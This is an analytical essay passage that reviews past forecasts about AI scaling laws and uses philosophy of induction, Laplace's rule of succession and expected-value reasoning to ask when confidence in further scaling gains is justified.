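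In "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017), Hestness and colleagues concluded that larger datasets and models would probably keep improving accuracy in a predictable way until error reached a floor. This forecast, which covered error but not new abilities, has held up well. They also thought that better network designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper. That claim has held up less well, because Gundlach and colleagues later plotted loss against compute and found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

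*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, September 2019) used the same curves to estimate what reaching particular targets would take. It projected that cutting the loss per word from 3.37 to 2.48 would take 100 times the data and a model with about 24 billion parameters. A model that predicted single characters would need 146 billion parameters. On a single chip, one pass through the data would take 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model.

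The paper correctly forecast how big models would become. Eight months later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. But the paper wrongly assumed these models would be recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and urged chip designers to support such networks better, while GPT-3 was a Transformer. The paper's loss targets are hard to check against GPT-3 because its developers used different text and split it into tokens differently.

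The best forecast of GPT-3's loss came from Kaplan and colleagues, who published their scaling curves in January 2020. Gwern notes that the GPT-3 models continued the trend for several more orders of magnitude. In the same paper, however, Kaplan and colleagues gave developers poor advice on model size.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), Sutton expected simpler methods that use more computation to keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. He based this on 70 years of AI research, where the simpler methods had eventually won in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The essay gives no figures or dates for the future, so it can't be used to predict what a developer would gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

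### Recalled afterwards

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, says he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he argued in the memo that clever techniques matter little and that seven things matter a lot: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep scaling, and two ways of keeping the numbers inside the network stable.

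The date is uncertain, because Amodei also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either date is well before GPT-3. More importantly, a summary given eight years later can't show how the memo was worded or how confident its author was. The list also makes the memo's claim hard to disprove, because a believer could blame a disappointing large run on narrow data, which is how Amodei now explains why GPT-1 generalised poorly.

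There is better evidence that Amodei took an early interest in scaling. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech-recognition paper, with Amodei as first author, in which errors fell as a power law in the amount of data. He was also less certain than he is reputed to have been. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was about a 50% chance they would lead to something like general intelligence.

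Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after seeing consistent returns to scale in several projects. He also recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave the company confidence it could scale the training of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and large gains in mathematics and programming followed.

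If Pachocki's account is accurate, OpenAI correctly judged from early results that an ability would grow with training, more than a year before the public saw any sign of it. But he gives no numbers, such as the score the team expected from a given amount of compute. His account of 2017 also shows how people remember successful bets more readily than others. The projects were robotics, language modelling and self-play in games, and he calls language the most notable "in retrospect". OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021, so someone who had bet on all three in 2017 would have a more mixed record than someone now remembered for betting on language.

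OpenAI acted on the belief by seeking far more compute than it had planned to use. This is stronger evidence of what its leaders thought at the time than anything they say now, though it doesn't show that their reasons were good.

### Gwern's essay

Gwern wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis" after seeing GPT-3, so the essay is not a forecast of GPT-3's results. In it, Gwern admits having expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, because several large models from 2019 and early 2020 had seemed to show diminishing returns. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and showed no bend.

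The essay's forecasts about later models have a mixed record. Gwern thought that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, which was bolder than most opinion at the time. But Gwern doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By the end of 2021, DeepMind had published Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia had published Megatron-Turing NLG, both larger than GPT-3.

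Gwern extended GPT-3's scaling curve to 1,000 times as much compute and calculated that the loss would fall from 1.73 to 1.24. Nobody can check this forecast because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute or its loss on comparable text.

The argument around that figure mixes two units. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% would bring. But the first number is in bits (base-2 logarithms), and the second uses natural logarithms. In the same unit, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall was about 25%. If a 25% fall came with such a visible jump in ability, each further fall might matter more than Gwern supposed. The error therefore made the case for scaling look weaker than it was, though Gwern still reached the optimistic conclusion.

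### The sceptics

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, published two months after GPT-3, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made the most quantitative sceptical forecast. They used data from 1,058 papers to estimate how much compute each gain in accuracy had taken. At the time, the best image classifier mislabelled 11.5% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. They projected that cutting this error rate to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They concluded that such progress would soon become unaffordable without much more efficient methods.

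The projection depended heavily on the fitted exponent. Their estimate from hardware use had compute growing as the 14th power of the improvement, so cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 116,000 times as much compute. Their other ImageNet estimate, a ninth power, gives about 1,800 times as much. An exponential formula that fitted roughly as well gave ten trillion times as much. The 5% target was also a poor one, because Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels on the test images were wrong.

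Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would keep depending on more compute, but they underestimated how much developers would pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold each year. Thompson and colleagues had also said that better methods could sustain progress, and developers improved their methods as well.

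Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He argued mainly that scaling laws measured the wrong thing, since a lower loss did not amount to comprehension. He also argued that the laws were observations that might stop holding. He cited studies in which larger models became more fluent but hardly more truthful, and recommended combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

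If the "wall" meant an end to large gains from bigger networks, GPT-4 disproved the claim a year later. Marcus had a better case on truthfulness. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 report that the model still invented facts, although it scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's own factual tests. On TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pretraining, and the large improvement came from later training. Marcus also made forecasts that are easier to score because they have a fixed date. In mid-2022 he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and converting any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check.

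In *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accepted that loss had fallen predictably but denied that one could infer much about abilities from this. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. They also saw signs that developers were running out of good text and were under pressure to make models smaller.

They were right to separate loss from ability, and benchmark studies have since partly supported them. Their evidence on abilities was soon out of date. They noted that language models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, but in December 2024 an early version of o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, the best-known test of that kind, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Pretraining loss also fell again in 2026 despite the limit on text. Neither result contradicts their claim about general intelligence, because both may have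 depended on new methods as well as scale. Developers nearly always change methods and scale together, so it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict the claim.

Ilya Sutskever, who had once called success guaranteed, was more cautious in a podcast interview in November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He said a hundred times more compute would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. Many listeners took this to mean scaling was over. A few days later he clarified that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

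The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began three months later, therefore contradicts those listeners' forecast but not Sutskever's. His claim was about what it takes to learn as well as a human, and he expected a system that could do this to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

### Compute overestimated, mathematics underestimated

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. It also cautioned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit it.

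Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reported less than one doubling in the next three years, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a training run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

In OpenAI's analysis, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5 times a year. The largest run in that analysis, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute for the largest runs therefore grew about 3,100 times in under eight years, doubling every eight months. At OpenAI's rate, it would have grown about 170 million times. The steep part of the trend came mainly from developers using more chips in parallel and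 spending more, and neither can grow tenfold a year for long.

The overestimate led some people to expect too little of AI. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined what would follow if experiments kept growing that fast. Others later calculated that a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that the trend would break and progress would stall. Their arithmetic was sound, but compute grew more slowly than they assumed, and developers got more from it.

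In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had found even their forecasts surprisingly high. The forecasters also predicted too low a score on MMLU, 57% when the result was 67.5%, but too high a score on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

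The winning model on MATH was Google's Minerva. It began as PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8%. Google trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which raised the score to 33.6%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised it to 50.3%. The forecasters were therefore about right on what scale alone would do in a year, but they badly underestimated how much further training and repeated attempts would add. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH had made a larger version of the same mistake when it extrapolated from existing models that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters.

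### Hindsight and selection

In an earlier interview, Patel introduced Amodei as one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. Gwern's essay praises a similar short list of believers. Patel and Gwern both singled these people out after scaling had worked, and people who bet on approaches that failed are seldom interviewed about it. If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no forecasts about AI by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and an interviewer who met only those 31 would think them remarkably far-sighted.

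Several of the early believers in scaling had evidence, and some had spent years collecting it, so their success wasn't necessarily luck. But it is weaker evidence for their reasoning than it looks, because nobody knows how many people reasoned in much the same way about something else and were wrong.

Hindsight also changes what people remember about their own positions and about who came first. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that he and his colleagues were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020, although Baidu had published power laws for four fields by the end of 2017. Written forecasts can be edited later. Gwern's essay now includes an editor's note, dated October 2025, that answers one of the essay's questions with "Roughly, yes". That note is clearly marked, but readers can't assume that every later edit will be.

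A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether the reasons for it were good. Sutton's conclusion about the success of general methods held, but he attributed that success ultimately to the falling cost of computation. Epoch AI finds that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, with better hardware contributing less. Someone who relied on Sutton's explanation to forecast the next decade would leave out spending, which is the part most likely to run into a limit. Conversely, Gwern's expectation of a bend at 100 billion parameters was wrong but had some support in the models then available.

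### What a fair score would need

A fair score would cover every forecast made by a group of forecasters chosen before the results were known. Each forecast would need a date, a measurable outcome and a probability. Forecasts about loss, abilities and general intelligence would need separate scores, since someone can be right about loss and wrong about the other two.

Judging these forecasts also requires a baseline. One common measure is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 50% that Amodei recalls giving scores 0.25 either way, as any 50% forecast would. If most researchers had put the chance at 5% and the event then happened, they would score 0.90, and 0.25 would look very good, but nobody recorded what most researchers thought. The MATH forecast can at least be compared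 with a prediction of no improvement, which would have missed by 43 percentage points. The forecasters missed by 38.

The forecasts are also not fully independent. Most of the early advocates look right because of the same few GPT models, so ten correct forecasts may be little better evidence than one. Forecasts about different models, spread over several years, would be stronger evidence.

Steinhardt's tournament met most of these conditions for a few benchmarks, and Marin's registered predictions meet them for loss. Claims about general intelligence don't meet them yet. In February 2026 Amodei gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Narayanan and Kapoor see virtually no chance that scaling alone will produce general intelligence. Both forecasts could be right if developers reach that level by combining scale with new methods, and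 neither side has published a test that would show how much scale contributed.

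## Whether confidence can be justified before the gains are seen

A forecaster can be right about a larger model by luck, so a good record doesn't show that the forecaster had good reasons beforehand. Those reasons have to come from existing evidence, and no amount of past data logically guarantees the next result. Philosophers have debated this problem for almost three centuries, and some of their answers help distinguish well-supported scaling forecasts from weak ones.

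### Rival curves

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because nature could change without contradiction. Experience can't support it either, because learning from experience already depends on it. Trusting a loss curve to continue because such curves usually have is therefore circular.

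In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support predicting that an emerald first examined after that date will be green and predicting that it will be blue.

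Scaling laws have the same problem. Suppose one law makes loss follow a power law at every scale, and another makes it follow the same power law up to the largest run so far and stay flat after that. Both fit every run to date equally well.

Most people would reject the second law because of its arbitrary switch. Goodman's answer was that what looks arbitrary depends on the words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, gives a version for curve fitting. Suppose some measurements lie on the straight line y = x. If we replace x with z = arcsin x, the same points lie on

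$$y = \sin z = z - \frac{z^3}{3!} + \frac{z^5}{5!} - \cdots$$

A procedure that looks for the simplest polynomial finds the line immediately in the first version but never finds the right curve in the second, because it always stops after finitely many terms.

Data that form a straight line when plotted against one variable can curve when plotted against another, and the data alone don't show which variable to use. For example, the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters helped give them a clean line with the wrong slope.

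### Facts that could license the inference

Norton thinks facts about a particular subject decide which inductions about it are good, so philosophers were wrong to look for one rule of induction that works for every subject. For example, in 1903 Marie Curie reported that radium chloride forms crystals of the same shape as barium chloride. She had prepared only a few tenths of a gram, yet other scientists accepted the claim for all radium chloride. Her samples were also all in Paris, but nobody would have accepted that all radium chloride is in Paris. Scientists accepted the claim about crystal shape because a century of research on minerals had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

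The matching fact about neural networks would be that their loss generally follows a power law. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that researchers have found such laws for images, sound and text, and for nearly every type of model. But this is better evidence that a new type of model or data will follow a power law at scales already tested than that a familiar type will keep following one at larger scales. Curie reasoned from some samples to others of the same substance, and the theory of crystals as regular lattices of atoms explained why a bigger sample would not behave differently. A scaling forecast extends a trend in size itself, and nobody has an equally good theory of why that trend should continue at every larger size.

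Norton's example of comets shows a stronger justification for extrapolating. Newton's mechanics implies that a comet's path is an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, so nineteenth-century astronomers knew the possible curves before they saw the comet. They fitted a parabola first, then an ellipse if the parabola fitted badly, and a hyperbola if both failed. Scaling researchers, by contrast, mostly choose a formula by how well it fits, and theories of why loss falls have not yet narrowed the choice much.

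Narrower facts can still support a particular forecast. A developer can check that it has enough fresh text, that the training recipe matches the one used in the small runs, and that training stayed stable as models grew. It can also study the mistakes of its largest model. If that model often mispredicts a name that appeared two pages earlier, the text still contains something for a larger model to learn, so the loss has room to fall, though this doesn't show how fast it will.

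Each of these facts rests on further inductions, so a sceptic can ask what justifies those. Norton accepts this. He compares scientific claims to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up with no single stone as the foundation. He also concedes that critics were right about his first attempt, which he now calls too hasty. Norton's approach has a practical use even for someone who doubts the arch. It replaces the question of whether the future will resemble the past in general, which nobody can test, with specific questions that a developer can answer, such as whether a planned run needs more text than the developer has.

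Norton also separates good inference from justified belief. An inference is good if the assumption it relies on is true, whether or not anyone knows that it is. By this standard, someone who bet on scaling in 2004 may have inferred well, since larger networks did improve predictably. But there was little evidence for that at the time, so high confidence would not have been justified.

### The extrapolator's circle

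Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, described a related difficulty in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Researchers often study one thing, such as a rat, to learn about another, such as a person. To know that the rat is a suitable stand-in, they seem to need to know how the process they are studying works in people. But if they knew that, they wouldn't need to study the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

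In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the cognitive scientist Trott reviews the book with language models in mind, asking whether experiments on these models can teach us about human minds. The circle also appears when a developer studies small models in place of a large one. The developer wants to know whether the small models represent the large one, but the obvious way to find out is to train the large one.

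The simplest response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least, because they then have the fewest specific reasons for doubt. Under this rule, a developer trying an entirely new design would be more justified in extrapolating than one who had studied a design for years and knew its weaknesses.

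Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers break a process into stages and compare the model with the target at the stages where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found this effect in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this partly from human cells in the laboratory.

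Developers have an advantage over biologists here because they build both the small model and the large one and know every difference they put in. But they can't examine the large model before it exists, whereas the biologists had human cells to study.

Some comparisons can be made before the run, for example by having small models repeat their text as often as the large one will. Others can only be made once the run has started. A model's loss after the first 5% of training already depends on its size, its text and its training settings. If the loss doesn't match the prediction at that point, at least one of these behaves differently at scale, and stopping the run then would save most of the money.

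Early agreement is weaker evidence than early disagreement, because some problems appear late, as instability did in one of the reinforcement learning recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested. Steel's method also depends on knowing where to look. Biologists suspected metabolism because they already knew that it often determines whether a substance causes cancer. Developers know several likely trouble spots for loss, so the method partly breaks the circle, but it can't rule out a problem that nobody has seen before.

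Justifying confidence in an ability before it appears depends on knowing the steps it requires. In long addition, smaller models already get some of the steps right, which helps researchers forecast when larger models will get the whole answer right. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for having a new idea in mathematics. On the MMLU exam, too, weaker models showed little partial progress for researchers to track.

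### What seven successes are worth

A rough probability can be put on the next step with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Assume that a trend has the same unknown chance q of surviving each tenfold increase in compute, that the steps are independent, and that before any evidence every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability density of q is (n+1)qⁿ. The chance of m more successes is then

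$$\int_0^1 q^m\,(n+1)\,q^n\,dq = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Kaplan and colleagues reported some trends over about seven orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude counts as one success, Laplace's rule of succession gives such a trend an 8/9 (89%) chance of continuing for one more tenfold step, 8/11 (73%) for three more, and 8/18 (44%) for ten more.

Counting in doublings hardly changes the answer, but the assumption about q before the evidence changes it a lot.

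| Assumption before the evidence | One more tenfold step | Three more |
|---|---|---|
| All values of q equally likely | 89% | 73% |
| The same, counted in doublings | 88% | 71% |
| Values of q near 0 and 1 more likely (the Jeffreys prior) | 94% | 84% |
| 50% chance that the trend can't fail in this range, otherwise the first row | 99% | 97% |

All four rows use the same seven successes. Someone who gives 73% and someone who gives 97% may therefore agree about every experiment.

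Norton points out that treating every value of q as equally likely is a strong claim, even though it sounds neutral. It implies only a 1% chance, before any evidence, that q is above 0.99. He accepts Laplace's rule for a case such as an urn that holds coins of every possible bias in equal numbers. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses seven heads in a row, the chance of another head is 8/9. Scaling involves no similar random draw that would make every value of q equally likely.

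Norton's comparison with human life shows how badly the rule can fail. Applied to waking up each morning, the rule implies that people get safer as they age, because each morning adds another success. It gives a 20-year-old about a 1 in 7,300 chance of not waking tomorrow, while American mortality tables imply about 1 in 311,000 for a man of that age. It gives a 100-year-old woman about a 1 in 36,500 chance, while the tables imply about 1 in 1,000. The rule overstates the 20-year-old's risk by a factor of roughly 40 and understates the 100-year-old's by a factor of roughly 36.

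A long run of successes can mean that a scaling trend is robust or that it is close to its end. Successive steps differ because each tenfold increase in compute costs about ten times as much as the last at constant prices. If data and model size grow together, it also needs about 3.2 times as much text. There is less evidence at the largest scales, where a single training run may be the only evidence for a step. The steps are also not independent. If the same mechanism drives all of them, they tend to succeed together, and once training has hit a hard limit, the next step will probably fail as well.

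Laplace knew that his calculation left out most of what people know. He used it to put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1, but said they were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The 89% estimate is probably too low for one more tenfold step with plenty of fresh text and an unchanged recipe, because published forecasts over larger gaps were accurate. But 73% may be too high for three more steps, because developers may run out of fresh text.

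### Whether the claim could turn out false

A prediction that fits every possible result can't gain support from any of them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin applied this test to scaling in 2024 and concluded that the weak scaling hypothesis passes and the strong one fails. The weak hypothesis is that loss keeps falling as a power law, which would be false if loss flattened. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities keep appearing, but it doesn't specify which abilities or when.

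The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. If loss flattens, a defender can blame poor tuning or repeated text, or argue that the model has reached the loss floor that the formula already includes. Marin's mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss than the team's registered forecast, and whether that counts against the law depends on how large a miss the team would have accepted. A forecast can be refuted only if it states the recipe, the compute, the expected loss and the margin of error.

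Part of the problem with the strong hypothesis comes from the definition of an emergent ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use two criteria from Schaeffer and colleagues: the ability appears suddenly, and nobody could easily have predicted it. Under the second criterion, an ability stops being emergent as soon as someone forecasts it correctly, so a successful prediction can never count as evidence for the hypothesis.

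Benchmark studies partly answer the objection because they don't require the predicted gains to be surprising. Ruan and colleagues forecast performance on particular tasks, and newer models could have proved those forecasts wrong. But some existing models had already partly succeeded at the tasks, so the studies don't answer the objection for abilities that no model has yet shown.

The "Direct Approach", which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, goes further by linking a level of loss to an achievement in advance. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains it through a judge who has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Suppose that the judge is ideal and that the floor E is the true unpredictability of human writing. Each token of human text then adds, on average, L − E to the evidence that a person wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge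 needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{L - E} = \frac{4.6}{L - E}$$

tokens. At a reducible loss of 0.10 that is 46 tokens, and at 0.01 it is 460. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length, which takes about 100 times the compute if the exponent is 0.15. If even an ideal judge could not tell a model's work from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, the model could presumably write the paper.

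This is a prediction about something nobody has seen, and it could fail if a model passed the test but could not do the work. But it is of limited use for planning because it gives only an upper limit. A model may learn to do the work while its style still gives it away. The prediction also depends on the floor, which researchers know poorly. The two fits to the Chinchilla data imply 20 and 29 tokens for the same model.

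Pachocki's forecast is less precise. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, as overfeed.news quotes him. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, he doesn't know which capabilities these will be and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today.

Unlike the strong hypothesis, the forecast gives a number on a fixed dataset, and it may be tested soon. OpenAI would get from its reported 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the pace METR measured for 2026, or in almost three years at the earlier pace. But "transformative" has no agreed threshold, and if nothing striking appears, a defender can say that nobody has looked in the right place.

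Impressive new abilities in 2027 would also be weak evidence that lower loss helps. Models improve even at a fixed base loss, as Ivanov found for open models, so such abilities would be likely even if lower loss contributed nothing. A better test would be to give the same later training to two base models, with losses of 0.76 and 0.69, and compare them on tasks chosen beforehand.

Zvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Taken literally, this is unsurprising, since outsiders had never seen the scale. But his broader complaint is fair, because although researchers have forecast scores on existing tests, nobody is known to have predicted the loss at which models would begin to solve open mathematical problems.

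But a developer who can't predict which abilities will appear may still be able to predict that some will. It could make this general claim testable by collecting 100 varied tasks on which every current model scores zero and predicting that a model at 0.69 will solve at least 20 of them.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin would still ask whether such tasks measure anything. They cite IQ tests, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored 150, and argue that these scores are meaningless because nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person. This is a strong objection to claims about a model's intelligence, but it matters less if the task's result is valuable in itself, as a correct proof is.

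### Trends in other technologies

Instead of assuming a prior, we can ask how long similar trends have lasted. Computer chips provide two famous examples, and they ended differently.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage are divided by k, it switches k times as fast, uses 1/k² of the power and takes up 1/k² of the area. Power per unit of area stays the same, so chips could become denser and faster without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, held for about thirty years.

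Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors leak some current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on by roughly a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by about ten. If engineers keep the voltage fixed while making transistors k times smaller and k times faster, the power per unit of area rises by a factor of k². Processor speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second.

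The leak had been too small to matter in earlier generations, so the trend in speed gave little warning. Someone who applied Laplace's rule to about a dozen successful generations would have given the next one a 93% chance of succeeding. The physics gave a better warning, since Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour did not scale. The case supports Norton's view that knowing the mechanism matters more than counting successes. It is also a reason to worry about loss curves, because researchers understand their mechanism less well.

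Moore's law outlasted Dennard scaling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The doubling later slowed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Moore's law resembles OpenAI's chart of loss by date, because both reflect what the technology allows and how hard companies push it. A scaling law is closer to Dennard scaling, since it describes the effect of a given change under fixed conditions. The chip trends also show why it matters which quantity people extrapolate. After 2005, transistor counts kept rising, but ordinary programs stopped getting faster at the old rate. Loss could likewise keep falling while useful ability stops improving at its old rate.

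Moore's law was also a useful forecast, even though it didn't specify which inventions would make each doubling possible. It gave a quantity and a rate, so anyone could check whether it was holding. Claims that scaling will keep bringing new abilities can't be checked this way, because there is no comparable count of abilities.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple formulas on the cost records of 62 technologies, which give a more balanced picture than two famous cases. Formulas in which cost falls at a steady rate over time, or as a power law in total production, predicted later costs fairly well from earlier data. This is some reason to expect smooth technological trends to continue for a while. But the sample leaves out technologies that failed too early to have long cost records, and evidence about falling costs may not apply to falling loss.

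### Believing and betting

A developer can have a good reason to train a larger model without believing that it will succeed. Suppose that a run costs $1 billion and brings in $5 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The developer estimates a 90% chance that training loss will stay on its curve, a 60% chance that a model with that loss will be much more useful, and a 60% chance that customers will then pay enough. The chance of all three is about 32%, so the developer should expect the run to fail. But the average revenue, about $1.6 billion, is more than the run costs, so a developer that can afford to lose $1 billion has reason to go ahead.

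A developer could also think the run will probably succeed and still have good reason not to start it. If success brought in only $1.1 billion, the run would need a 91% chance of success to break even, so being 85% sure would not be enough. Heavy spending on larger models is therefore poor evidence that the people paying for them think success is likely, let alone that they are right.

How much the disagreement over priors matters depends on the bet's break-even probability. If the decision depended only on the loss curve holding for three more tenfold steps, the estimates of 73% and 97% would both justify a bet that breaks even at 20%, but only the 97% estimate would justify one that breaks even at 91%.

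Regulators can apply the same arithmetic to harms. If preparing for a dangerous ability costs $1 billion and would halve damage of $100 billion, it is worth doing at any probability above 2%. A regulator could therefore prepare even if it thinks the ability will probably not appear. The developer may leave this damage out of its calculation because other people would bear most of it, so a run can be a good bet for the company even when the public should expect to lose from it.

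This reasoning needs a limit, because otherwise a large enough invented harm could justify any expense. A regulator therefore needs some evidence that the probability is above the break-even point and has to compare the expense with other uses of the money. The weak evidence that lower loss brings new abilities could justify a probability above a 2% threshold, even though it would not justify being 90% sure.

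Pachocki's proposal that developers pause at agreed levels of loss is easiest to defend as a precaution of this kind. KIberblick reports that his urgency comes from results in mathematics, where solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research, and doubts that work on oversight would keep up. The pauses could be worthwhile even if such abilities were unlikely to appear at a loss of 0.70. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues from uncertainty. He wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight because of what researchers don't know about aligning them.

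The value of such limits depends on how much they would slow progress. If Ivanov's result for open models also holds for the leading developers, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, since later training would continue. He is unsure whether the result would hold under a cap, because developers would then put more effort into methods that the cap does not restrict.

Steel describes the same problem with an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year, and at first almost everyone gained. But two crops required faster harvesting, so landowners began to rent machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, whose wages fell. The project changed the relationships that had made its early results look promising. Similarly, if a regulator caps loss because loss has tracked ability in the past, the cap may weaken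 that link, so the regulator would have to keep measuring abilities directly.
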